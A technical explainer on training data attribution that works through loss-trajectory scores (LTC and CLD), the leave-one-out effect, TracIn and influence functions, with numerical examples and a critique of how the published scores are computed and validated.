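# Attributing Model Behaviour to Training Examples from Their Loss Trajectories

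## What training data attribution asks and what a loss record contains

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a machine learning model's behaviour on a given input. If an image classifier labels a photograph of a ship as a truck, an engineer may want to know which training images contributed to the error. The motive is mostly practical. People can interpret training images more easily than a neural network's parameters, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that someone who finds the responsible images can relabel them, delete them or collect better ones.

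The idea is older than deep learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to the study of outliers in linear regression. In one of their illustrations, the data lie along y = 2x except for one point at x = 5, y = 1.2. A least-squares fit to all the points tilts so far towards this outlier that it predicts every point badly. Without the outlier, the fit returns to y = 2x, and the difference between the two fits is that point's influence.

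Most attribution methods for neural networks either use gradients or retrain the model on altered data. Using the losses that a training run already computes takes much less computation. Two scores developed at Purdue University are based on these losses. *Finding the Muses* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Loss Trajectory Correlation (LTC), and *Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) introduced its successor, Correlation of Loss Differences (CLD).

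### How a classifier trains

The running example is ResNet-9, a small convolutional network that classifies images. Nagaraj and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 when they compared LTC with other attribution methods. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, trucks, cats and frogs, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

For each photograph the network outputs ten probabilities, one per class. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong this output is. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss is written L(z; θ) because it depends on the photograph with its label, z, and on the network's parameters, θ, which are its millions of adjustable numbers.

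The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving all the parameters a small enough distance in the direction opposite to the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

Training repeats this move many times. In *stochastic gradient descent*, the training program draws a random batch of images, computes the loss and gradient for them, averages the gradients, and takes a small step:

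θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (average gradient over the batch at θₜ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a batch holds 500 images. The step is calculated to lower the loss on only those 500, but it changes parameters that the network uses for every image, so it also raises some losses and lowers others among the remaining 49,500 training images and photographs outside the training set. Attribution is largely an attempt to track these side effects.

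One pass through all the training images is an *epoch*. With batches of 500, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 100 steps. The program then shuffles the images and starts again. A plausible run of 100 epochs takes 10,000 steps. A *checkpoint* is the set of parameters at one moment in training, often the end of an epoch.

Researchers measure generalisation by the loss on *held-out* examples, which they keep out of training. A low loss on the training images is weak evidence of generalisation, because a large network can memorise them. Researchers often call a held-out example the query when they are studying the model's behaviour on that particular example.

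The choice of held-out data matters because a test set that has helped to pick the training images no longer gives an independent check on the result. In the LTC experiments on selecting training data, Nagaraj and colleagues scored training images against the entire test set and then measured final accuracy on that same set. For CLD, they instead held out 10% of the training data from CIFAR-100 (a version of the collection with 100 classes) and 1% from the much larger ImageNet, with equal numbers from each class.

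### The counterfactual question

To say that a training image contributed to a prediction is to say something about a case that did not happen: had the image been absent, the prediction would have been different. The simplest way to make this exact is the *leave-one-out effect*, which statisticians have used since at least 1982. Let θ be the parameters after training on everything, and θ₋ᵢ the parameters after training on everything except example i. The effect of i on a query q is

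L(q; θ₋ᵢ) − L(q; θ)

Suppose the loss on a held-out photograph of a cat is 0.40 after normal training and 0.43 after training without image i. The effect of image i is +0.03, so it helped. If the loss without image i were 0.35, the effect would be −0.05, so the image would have hurt.

Leaving an example out of training is a special case of changing its weight. Training minimises the average of n losses, in which each example has weight 1/n. Adding ε to the weight of example i makes it count more when ε is positive and removes it when ε = −1/n. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains influence functions this way: they use calculus instead of retraining to find the effect of an infinitely small ε.

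Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them can give a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a regularised logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model that is simple enough for exact answers and whose training objective has only one optimum. The ranking also depended on the behaviour under study. Effects on the query's loss gave a markedly different order from effects on the raw score for a class, before its conversion into a probability. The largest gap came from the assumed training process. A ranking based on one additional gradient step on each example was nearly uncorrelated with a ranking based on a tiny reweighting followed by complete re-optimisation of the model.

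These quantities differ even when computed exactly, so approximation error doesn't explain the gaps between them. A disagreement between a loss-based score and a gradient-based score therefore doesn't by itself show that either is wrong. Testing them requires first specifying the behaviour, the change to the data and the training process, then comparing each score with the effect of that change on that behaviour.

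The leave-one-out effect, too, can understate the influence of similar examples. Suppose the training set holds two nearly identical photographs of the same frog. Removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both get an effect near zero, but removing both might make the model's predictions noticeably worse. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

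### Why retraining cannot settle it for every example

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on all the data and one with each example omitted. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, so it would take 50,001 runs. The runs are independent, so a large enough cluster could do them in parallel, and anyone who stored all the resulting models could then examine new queries without further training. But for a large language model, even one additional run may be infeasible.

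The actual amount of computation is higher, because training is random. Runs start from random parameters and shuffle the batches differently, so two models trained on exactly the same data give somewhat different losses on the same query. This variation can easily hide the effect of one photograph in 50,000. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but the error of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd put the number of models needed for a whole training set on the order of n/σ², where σ is the acceptable error.

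*LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the leave-one-out effects of 50 text sequences on GPT2-small, a small language model, with a training set of only 1,024 sequences. Each repetition consisted of one run on the full training set and 50 runs that each omitted one sequence. These runs shared their starting parameters and batch order, which removes much of the noise, but the paper still averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Testing all 1,024 sequences in the same way would have taken 51,250 runs.

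Some designs require less computation. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, for example, trained models on random subsets of the data and compared the models trained with a given example to those trained without it, so every run gave information about every example. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this still took 4,000 models for CIFAR-10. The method also measures an example's average effect over many possible runs rather than its effect on a particular model.

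Retraining therefore works best for checking estimates, on small models and for a sample of the data. In other cases, researchers rely on the estimates themselves. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) frames the aim as predicting how a quantity such as held-out loss would have changed under a different training set, without training on that set. These predictions usually rely on gradients, which both TracIn and influence functions use.

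### What a loss record contains

A per-example loss record is a table with a row for each training example and a column for each epoch. Each cell holds the loss on that example at that epoch. A second, smaller table holds the same information for the held-out examples. One row, read from left to right, is the example's *loss trajectory*.

In the running example, most rows would begin near 2.3, the loss of a network that gives each of the ten classes the same probability. The row for a clear photograph of a ship might then run 1.1, 0.4, 0.2 and stay low. The row for a photograph of a truck wrongly labelled "cat" might climb to 3 or 4 while the network learns what trucks look like, and fall only late in training, once the network has memorised that example.

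A loss record is appealing because it is small and easy to collect. It holds one number per example per epoch, so 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 make 5 million numbers, or about 20 megabytes at four bytes each. By contrast, the gradient for a single image has as many entries as the network has parameters. Ordinary training already computes the loss on every image in a batch before it computes the gradient, and Nagaraj and colleagues describe CLD as relying on numbers "that standard training already produces". Training programs normally average these losses over the batch and discard the separate values, so keeping them takes a small change to the code and hardly any computing. Held-out examples never appear in a training batch, so their losses need a separate forward pass, which runs the network without computing gradients.

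A loss record has to come from the training run itself or from checkpoints saved along the way, so nobody can reconstruct it from the finished model alone. Nagaraj and colleagues list this among the limitations of LTC. A more important limitation for attribution is that the record describes a single run, in which all 50,000 photographs stay in the training set from start to finish. The leave-one-out effect compares that run with one in which a photograph is missing, so inferring the effect from a loss record requires a further argument.

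### Logged losses and re-evaluated losses

There are two ways to fill in the table, and they give different numbers. One is to *log* each image's loss as its batch comes up in training, which takes less compute. The other is to stop at a checkpoint, usually the end of an epoch, and *re-evaluate* the loss on every training image with the parameters fixed.

The losses logged in one column come from different versions of the network, because the program updates the network after each batch. In an epoch of 100 steps, it computes the last batch's losses 99 updates after the first batch's. Early in training, when losses fall fast, an image can look easier than another just because its batch came later. The problem is worse for differences between neighbouring columns, which both LTC and CLD use. The program reshuffles the images every epoch, so two images' loss changes for the same epoch may cover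 very different stretches of training. An image's two losses may be a single step apart, if it comes up in the last batch of one epoch and the first batch of the next, or 199 steps apart, if it comes up in the first batch and then the last.

Random changes to the images add more noise. Most practitioners randomly crop and mirror training images to get more out of their data, as Nagaraj and colleagues did for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each logged loss is then for the version of the image generated in that epoch. If one epoch's crop shows a dog's whole head and the next shows mostly grass, the loss can rise even though the network has become no worse at recognising the dog.

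Re-evaluation removes both problems if it uses the same uncropped image each time. All the entries in a column then come from one set of parameters, so they can be compared with the held-out losses, which are always computed at a fixed checkpoint. Each column requires an additional forward pass over the whole training set.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues faced this choice well before LTC. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), they wanted to count how often a network starts misclassifying an image it had classified correctly. They called checking every image after every update "prohibitively expensive", so they checked each image only when it appeared in the current batch. They acknowledged that the resulting count is a lower bound, since a network can forget an image and relearn it between two appearances. A lower bound is good enough for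 ranking images by how often the network forgets them. Correlating trajectories is more demanding, because the entries for different examples have to match up in time.

The LTC and CLD papers are inconsistent about whether training losses are re-evaluated after each epoch or logged during training. In the pseudocode for both scores, Nagaraj and colleagues update the model for an epoch and then re-evaluate every training example, storing its loss at the new parameters. Their compute estimates, however, include only the forward passes on held-out data, which is correct only if the training losses are logged during training. Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores has to choose between running extra forward passes on the training set and using logged losses, which are recorded at different moments and, with the usual cropping, on different crops of the same photograph.

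## How loss changes are turned into a score

LTC and CLD both begin by turning each loss trajectory into a list of *loss changes*. A loss change is the loss at one checkpoint minus the loss at the checkpoint before it:

ΔLₜ(z) = Lₜ(z) − Lₜ₋₁(z)

Here Lₜ(z) is the loss on example z after epoch t. A negative change means the network got better at z during that epoch. A run of 100 epochs gives 100 changes per example, and both scores measure how closely a training example's changes follow those of held-out data.

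### Loss Trajectory Correlation

Nagaraj and colleagues defined LTC in March 2025 as the correlation between the loss changes of one training example and those of one held-out example. The definition leaves the kind of correlation open. In their experiments they used Pearson's, which for two lists x and y of the same length is

ρ(x, y) = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. The top of the fraction is positive if x and y tend to be above their own averages in the same epochs and below them in the same epochs. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and +1.

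The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the whole training set and record the loss on every training example and every held-out example after each epoch.
2. Subtract neighbouring losses to get the loss changes.
3. Correlate the changes of every training example with those of every held-out example.
4. Average each training example's correlations over all the held-out examples.
5. Rank the training examples by this average and keep the top k as a *coreset*, a small subset meant to train a model nearly as well as the whole set.

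Someone who wants to know why the network misclassified a particular ship needs only the pairwise scores from step 3. The average in step 4 is for judging how useful a training example is in general. Computing it for all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, with the 10,000 test images as the held-out set, takes 500 million correlations.

Computing the first loss change requires the loss of the untrained network, but the pseudocode records losses only after each epoch's update. An implementer has to evaluate the network once before training or drop the first change. The choice can matter because losses often fall fastest in the first epoch, and Pearson correlation gives the most weight to changes far from the average. Step 5 of the pseudocode ranks all classes together, whereas in the experiments Nagaraj and colleagues took equal numbers from each class.

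### A worked example

Suppose a network trains for four epochs. The table gives its loss on a held-out photograph of a ship and on two training photographs of ships, A and B.

| | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ship | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Example A | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Example B | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

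Subtracting neighbouring losses gives four changes for each photograph. Pearson correlation then subtracts the average change, which leaves the deviations in the last column.

| | Loss changes | Average | Deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ship | −0.6, −0.3, −0.4, −0.1 | −0.35 | −0.25, +0.05, −0.05, +0.25 |
| Example A | −0.7, −0.4, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.45 | −0.25, +0.05, −0.05, +0.25 |
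| Example B | −0.1, −0.4, −0.3, −0.6 | −0.35 | +0.25, −0.05, +0.05, −0.25 |

The deviations for A are identical to those for the held-out ship. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.0625 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0625 = 0.13. The squared deviations in each list also add up to 0.13, so the score is 0.13 / √(0.13 × 0.13) = +1. For B, every deviation has the opposite sign, so the products add up to −0.13 and the score is −1.

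B therefore gets the lowest possible score, although its loss and the held-out loss both fall at every epoch and fall by 1.4 in total. They differ only in timing, as the held-out loss falls most in the first epoch and least in the last, while the loss on B does the reverse.

This result comes from subtracting the averages. *Cosine similarity* is the same formula without that subtraction. For B, the products of the raw changes are 0.06, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06, which add up to 0.36. The squared changes in each list add up to 0.62, so the cosine similarity is 0.36 / 0.62, or about +0.58. For A it is just under +1. B still ranks below A on this measure, but it counts as moving with the held-out ship.

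The same subtraction can also make an example's score misleadingly high. Suppose a third training photograph, C, shows a truck mislabelled "ship", and its loss runs 2.3, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.7. The changes are +0.1, +0.4, +0.3 and +0.6, with an average of +0.35, so the deviations are −0.25, +0.05, −0.05 and +0.25. These match the held-out ship's deviations, so C scores +1, like A, even though its loss rises at every epoch while the held-out loss falls. Its cosine similarity is −0.58.

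### What a negative score means

The LTC paper (Nagaraj et al.) describes a positive score as a sign that the two losses tend to fall together, and a negative score as a sign of "conflicting learning dynamics", in which reducing the loss on the training example increases the loss on the held-out one. It illustrates the negative case with a pair of trajectories that move in opposite directions. Such pairs exist, but B shows that a pair can have a negative score without moving in opposite directions, and C shows that a pair that does move in opposite directions can have a positive score.

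A negative score means only that, in epochs when the loss on the training example falls by more than its own average, the held-out loss tends to fall by less than its own average, or to rise. This matches the paper's description only if both averages are close to zero.

Subtracting the average loss change distorts a long run much less than the four-epoch example. The average is the final loss minus the initial loss, divided by the number of epochs. A network that gives 100 classes equal probability has a loss of about 4.6, so even if an image's loss falls from there to zero over the 164 epochs of a CIFAR-100 run, the average change is only about −0.03 per epoch. The changes in the first few epochs can be many times larger.

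Using Pearson correlation instead of cosine similarity can still change the score. Suppose that in a run of 100 epochs, the held-out loss falls by the same amount in each of the first ten epochs and then stays flat, while the loss on a training example stays flat until the last ten epochs and then falls by the same amount in each. The cosine similarity is 0 because the two losses never change in the same epoch, but the Pearson correlation is about −0.11, even though neither loss ever rises. A training example that the network never learns, and whose loss only jitters at random, would have a Pearson correlation around zero, so on average it would rank above the example learned late.

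The offset also appears in the proof of a convergence theorem for CLD. Nagaraj and colleagues start from a perfect correlation, in which each change in the training loss equals a positive multiple of the held-out change plus a constant offset. They then assume that the offset is about zero, arguing that losses eventually fall to zero and that the average change is small compared with the variation. The offset is −0.1 for A in the worked example, but for the mislabelled truck it is +0.7, which is larger than any single change in either list.

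In the CLD paper, Nagaraj and colleagues describe low scores more cautiously. They say that training images with low or negative scores are usually atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, and illustrate this with photographs of tigers. That description fits an image like B, which the network learned late, better than "conflicting" does.

### Why changes, and why Pearson

Correlating the raw losses would be simpler, but it hardly separates the examples. In the worked example, the held-out ship's raw losses correlate at nearly +1 with A's and at +0.90 with B's. Most losses start high and end low, so the losses of almost any two examples that the network learns will correlate strongly. The same problem arises with two economic series that both grow over time.

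Using changes in loss removes part of this shared trend, and Pearson correlation removes the rest by subtracting the average change. If a loss falls in a straight line, its changes are all equal, so subtracting their average leaves zero. For other losses, the timing of the faster and slower stretches remains. LTC and CLD are therefore best understood as measuring whether the network learns two things at the same time, relative to the average pace of each.

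There is also a theoretical reason to use changes in the loss rather than its level. For a small training step, the change in an example's loss is approximately the dot product of the example's gradient and the step, so a list of changes contains some information about gradients. The level of the loss has no such direct link to the latest step.

Loss changes are noisier than the losses themselves. If each recorded loss has an independent random error, the difference between two losses has twice the error variance. Each error also affects two neighbouring changes in opposite directions. For example, a loss that is too high by 0.1 at epoch 50 makes the change at epoch 50 too high and the change at epoch 51 too low. Errors that are independent between examples push the correlation towards zero. This is another reason to re-evaluate training losses at a fixed checkpoint instead of logging them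 during training.

In both papers, Nagaraj and colleagues say they chose Pearson correlation because it is easy to compute and is not affected by scale. Multiplying all of an example's loss changes by ten leaves its score the same, so a hard photograph with large swings in its loss can be compared with an easy one. But the score also ignores how much the network learned. If the loss on a very easy training image falls by 0.006, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.001, the image scores +1 with the held-out ship, although its total fall is a hundredth of the ship's. Changes this small are also the most easily obscured by noise.

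A rank correlation, which replaces each change with its position from smallest to largest, would be less sensitive to a few extreme epochs. B would still score −1, because ranks are also relative to the rest of the list.

### Correlation of Loss Differences

CLD followed in August 2025, and Nagaraj and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It reverses the order of averaging and correlating. LTC correlates a training example with each held-out example and averages the results. CLD first averages the loss changes of the held-out examples, epoch by epoch, and then correlates each training example with this average:

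CLD(z) = ρ(changes of z, average changes of the held-out examples)

The general definition averages over the whole held-out set, but the procedure Nagaraj and colleagues use averages only over the held-out examples with the same label as z. The program records losses in the same way as for LTC, then computes one average held-out trajectory per class. It scores each training image against the average for its class, for example a training ship against the average held-out ship, so each image needs one correlation instead of thousands. It then keeps a fixed number of top-scoring images from each class.

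The two orders of averaging can rank examples differently even when both use the same held-out set. The reason is visible from a short calculation. Let s_q be the standard deviation of the loss changes of held-out example q, and s̄ the standard deviation of the average held-out changes. Then, for Q held-out examples,

CLD(z) = (1/Q) · Σ (s_q / s̄) · LTC(q, z)

CLD is thus a weighted sum of the pairwise LTC scores. Each held-out example's weight is proportional to how much its loss changes vary, whereas LTC's average weights all held-out examples equally. The factor s̄ is the same for every training example scored against the same held-out examples, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If the loss changes of all the held-out examples varied equally, the two scores would produce the same ranking.

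They can also produce opposite rankings. Suppose the record starts a few epochs into training, when the network already recognises two of three held-out ships. The loss on each of these two runs 0.20, 0.14, 0.11, 0.07, 0.06, the same pattern as the earlier held-out ship at a tenth of the size. The third ship is still hard, and its loss runs 2.3, 2.2, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9, like B's. Example A has a correlation of +1 with each easy ship and −1 with the hard one, so its average is +0.33. Example B's average is −0.33, so LTC ranks A first.

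The hard ship's changes outweigh those of the other two in the average of the three held-out trajectories. The average changes are about −0.07, −0.15, −0.13 and −0.21, with larger drops towards the end. B's changes have a correlation of +1 with these averages and A's have −1, so CLD ranks B first.

Which order is better depends on what the score is for. CLD follows the average held-out loss, which is the usual measure of generalisation and the quantity practitioners normally try to reduce. The hard ship contributes most to changes in that average. LTC gives the same weight to held-out images whose losses barely move, even though those small changes may be mostly noise. But a few held-out images whose losses swing widely, perhaps because their labels are wrong, can dominate a CLD average, while LTC gives them no more weight than any other image.

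The two scores also have different ranges. A CLD score can reach +1 if a training example follows the average exactly, but an averaged LTC score can do so only if all the held-out examples have perfectly correlated changes, which never happens with real images. A cut-off such as 0.5 therefore means something different for each score.

### Comparing within a class

Nagaraj and colleagues give two reasons for using one trajectory per class. It fits the common practice of selecting equal numbers of images from each class, and it matches each training image with the held-out images most relevant to its label, which they say reduces the variance of the estimated correlations. Networks learn classes at different rates. If a network learns frogs early and cats late, an average over all classes would favour frogs for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of individual photographs.

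But a class average uses fewer images. Holding out 10% of CIFAR-100 gives 50 images per class, and holding out 1% of ImageNet gives about 13 (12,812 images across 1,000 classes). One badly labelled photograph among 13 can noticeably shift the average, particularly since CLD gives more weight to variable losses. Matching by class reduces the overall error only if the difference in pace between classes is larger than the noise from having so few images.

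Matching by label also limits what the score can detect. CLD compares a truck mislabelled "cat" with held-out cats, so if the photograph makes the network worse at recognising trucks, the score does not measure that harm. LTC averages over the whole held-out set, which includes trucks, but they make up only a tenth of a balanced set with ten classes. CLD scores from different classes are also not directly comparable, because each class has its own reference trajectory, so a ship with a score of 0.6 is not necessarily more useful than a frog with 0.5.

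For a single query, CLD is the same as the pairwise LTC score. Nagaraj and colleagues use this single-query form when they compare CLD with other attribution methods, replacing the class average with the loss changes of one held-out example.

### How stable the scores are

Nagaraj and colleagues tested how much of the trajectory CLD needs by training ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet-9, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, with a checkpoint after each. They recomputed the scores from only the first 30 or 45 checkpoints, and from every second or third checkpoint across the whole run. With each set of scores, they selected subsets of the training data of various sizes, trained a new network on each subset and measured its accuracy.

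With the first 30 or 45 checkpoints, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 90. Accuracy also held when using every second checkpoint, and it fell slightly with every third. The authors conclude that the informative part of the signal appears early in training. That is plausible, since the largest loss changes usually come early and so dominate the correlation. In these runs, the learning rate was also cut by a factor of ten at epochs 30 and 60, which typically makes the loss fall suddenly again. The first 30 checkpoints cover almost none of the training after the first cut, so the result suggests that CLD can select useful subsets without losses from that later period.

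The test measures how useful the selected subsets are, and is weaker evidence about the scores of individual images. Two different subsets can train equally good networks. With half of ImageNet, a random subset gave 64.1% accuracy and a CLD subset 65.8%, so even a large change in the ranking might barely affect accuracy. Someone who wants to know whether a particular photograph harmed the model needs that photograph's score to be stable. The score is likely to be unstable for an image like B, which the network learns late, because early in the run its loss has hardly started to fall and its score depends largely on noise. Rank correlations between the full and shortened scores, or the overlap between the selected subsets, would test stability directly.

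CLD scores reportedly change very little with the random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of a training run. Nagaraj and colleagues computed the scores on ImageNet with five seeds and report that, for every pair of seeds, the average absolute difference between the scores of the same image was below 0.00001.

This is surprisingly small for a score that runs from −1 to +1. As a rough guide, estimating a true correlation of 0.9 from 90 independent pairs of numbers gives a standard error of about 0.02, which is 2,000 times the reported difference. Loss changes are not independent draws, and the large falls that recur in every run should make CLD vary less than this estimate suggests. Even so, agreement to five decimal places would require almost the same loss trajectories in every run, and runs with different seeds learn individual images at somewhat different times.

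The held-out data make the figure harder to explain. In their main experiments, Nagaraj and colleagues drew a new held-out split for each seed. If they did so here too, each class's reference trajectory came from a different set of about 13 photographs in each run, and that alone should change the scores by more than 0.00001. The runs may have shared more than the description implies, such as the split or the starting parameters, or the difference may have been calculated on another scale. When they compared attribution methods on CIFAR-10, they trained ten models for the loss-based score, as they did for several of the gradient-based ones, though one would have been enough if the scores agreed this closely. Until someone reproduces the figure, it is safer to compute scores from several runs and check how much they vary.

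### What a user has to choose

Two people can apply the CLD formula to the same dataset and get different scores, for example if they collect training losses differently. The two papers leave the collection method unclear, but the code that Nagaraj and colleagues released for CLD evaluates the whole training set in a separate pass after each epoch by default. Its other defaults are CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 164 epochs and a held-out share of 10%.

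The next choice is how often to record the losses. On the project page, *CLD*, Nagaraj advises recording every epoch or every few epochs, and using early checkpoints or every second or third epoch when time is short. The paper's results support this for selecting subsets, where using every third checkpoint made results only slightly worse. Regular spacing is important because a change measured over a longer gap may outweigh the others in the correlation. Many training programs save checkpoints densely at first and sparsely later, for example after epochs 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50, so the last change covers 40 epochs of training. With only a handful of checkpoints, correlations are often large by chance. With two changes per example, the score is always exactly +1 or −1, unless one of the lists is constant, which makes the score undefined.

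The held-out set defines what counts as generalisation, so it has to resemble the data the model will be used on. Nagaraj recommends keeping it representative within each class and warns against filling it with atypical or mislabelled images. It also has to be separate from the test set. If a dataset has no class labels, the user can either apply the general definition of CLD, which takes one average over all the held-out data, or decide how to group the examples.

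The user also chooses the model that produces the losses. It can be a *proxy model*, a smaller network used to score the data for a larger one. Nagaraj considers ResNet-18 a sufficient proxy for image classification. With a proxy, the scores reflect the order in which the smaller network learned the images, and the larger one may learn them in a different order.

Computing both Pearson correlation and cosine similarity from the same loss record takes almost no extra computation, and comparing their signs is a simple check. If an example has a negative Pearson score and a positive cosine similarity, like B, its loss probably fell along with the held-out loss but at different times. If the Pearson score is positive and the cosine similarity is negative, as for the mislabelled truck, the loss trajectory is worth inspecting before treating the example as helpful.

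## How TracIn and influence functions use gradients

TracIn and influence functions, unlike LTC and CLD, compare the loss gradient of each training example with that of a held-out example. TracIn adds up the effects of individual training steps, while an influence function estimates how reweighting an example would change the final model.

### The effect of one step

Let g(q) be the gradient of the loss on a held-out example q, and g(z) the gradient of the loss on a training example z, both at the current parameters θₜ. After a small step, the loss on q is approximately

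L(q; θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(q; θₜ) + g(q) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

This *first-order expansion* treats the loss as a straight slope over the length of the step. Halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. If the training program uses only z for the step, the parameters move by −η g(z), so

L(q; θₜ) − L(q; θₜ₊₁) ≈ η g(q) · g(z)

The left side is the fall in the held-out loss. The dot product on the right is the *gradient inner product* of the two examples. A small step on z lowers the loss on q if this product is positive and raises it if the product is negative.

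Suppose a network has only two parameters, u and v, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient for a held-out ship is (0.6, 0.2). The table shows the effect of taking a gradient step using only a training ship and of taking one using only a training truck.

| Step on | Gradient | Inner product with the held-out ship | Change in held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ship | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | −0.040 |
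| Training truck | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.18 + 0.08 = −0.10 | +0.010 |

If both photographs are in one batch, the program averages their gradients to (0.1, 0.45), and the held-out loss falls by 0.1 × (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.015. The step is the average of the two separate steps, so each photograph contributes half the change in loss it would cause alone. The training ship contributes −0.020 and the truck +0.005.

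### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built TracIn from this calculation. They start with an ideal form, for a program that trains on one example at a time:

TracInIdeal(z, q) = Σ [L(q; θₜ) − L(q; θₜ₊₁)], over the steps t that use z

In the ideal form, each step uses exactly one training example, so the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on q over training. But this form requires choosing q before training begins, and real training uses batches. Replacing each actual loss change with the gradient inner product makes it possible to divide credit within a batch, since each of the b examples then gets a share of (1/b) · η g(q) · g(z).

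Computing these shares for every step would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ instead:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g(z; θᵢ) · g(q; θᵢ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before checkpoint i. The derivation assumes that, between checkpoints, the program visits each example once and keeps the learning rate constant. Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the formula as the effect z would have had if the program had trained on it at each checkpoint, so the score makes sense even for an example outside the training set.

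A training example with a positive score is a *proponent* of q, and one with a negative score is an *opponent*. The terms are deliberately neutral, because if q has the wrong label, its proponents are the examples that helped the network learn the mistake. In a network trained on ImageNet, Pruthi and colleagues found that the opponents of an image of a church included images of castles, and the opponents of an image of a chameleon included images of a related lizard, broccoli and jackfruit.

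The first-order expansion predicted loss changes well on a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes across training steps and 100 test images. The choice of checkpoints matters more. Pruthi and colleagues got better approximations from checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly than from the same number of evenly spaced checkpoints, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

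TracIn's ranking of training images also changes between checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some CIFAR-10 images, then ranked the training images by their influence on their own loss. The top tenth of the ranking held more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. TracIn therefore depends partly on the timing that LTC and CLD measure, but it weights each point in training by the size of the gradients.

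Under that weighting, a training image that the network misclassifies can be a strong proponent or opponent of many unrelated queries, because its gradient is large. Pruthi and colleagues removed such images before inspecting their lists. Others divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity.

### The influence function

TracIn accounts for what happened during one training run. Influence functions, like the leave-one-out effect, concern where the parameters would have ended up with different data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning.

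Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise it. Adding a small weight ε to example z changes the objective to R(θ) + ε L(z; θ) and moves the minimum to θ* + Δ. The derivation of Δ has three steps.

1. At the new minimum the gradient of the new objective is zero: ∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z; θ* + Δ) = 0.
2. For a small shift, ∇R(θ* + Δ) ≈ ∇R(θ*) + HΔ. The *Hessian* H is a square table of the second derivatives of R, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The term ∇R(θ*) is zero, because θ* was the old minimum. In the other part of the equation, the shift changes ε ∇L(z) by an amount of order ε², which is negligible.
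3. What remains is HΔ + ε g(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(z).

By the first-order expansion, the loss on q changes by g(q) · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

I(z, q) = −g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

This is minus the held-out gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. A negative value means that extra weight on z lowers the loss on q, so helpful examples have negative influence here but positive scores in TracIn. Many later papers drop the minus sign so that helpful examples have positive values. Setting ε = −1/n removes z and gives an estimated leave-one-out effect of (1/n) · g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

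### What the Hessian adds

Without H⁻¹, the formula would be a gradient inner product, like a single term of TracIn. The two-parameter network can illustrate the difference, assuming it has finished training. The average loss curves steeply in u, with a second derivative of 4, and gently in v, with a second derivative of 0.25. The two parameters don't interact, so multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each parameter's product of gradients by its second derivative. The held-out gradient is still (0.6, 0.2), and the table compares two training photographs, F and G.

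| | Gradient | Gradient inner product | With the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.30/4 + 0.02/0.25 = 0.155 |
| G | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 | 0.06/4 + 0.10/0.25 = 0.415 |

TracIn, using this one checkpoint, ranks F first with twice G's score, but the influence function ranks G first with almost three times F's score (the table leaves out the minus sign).

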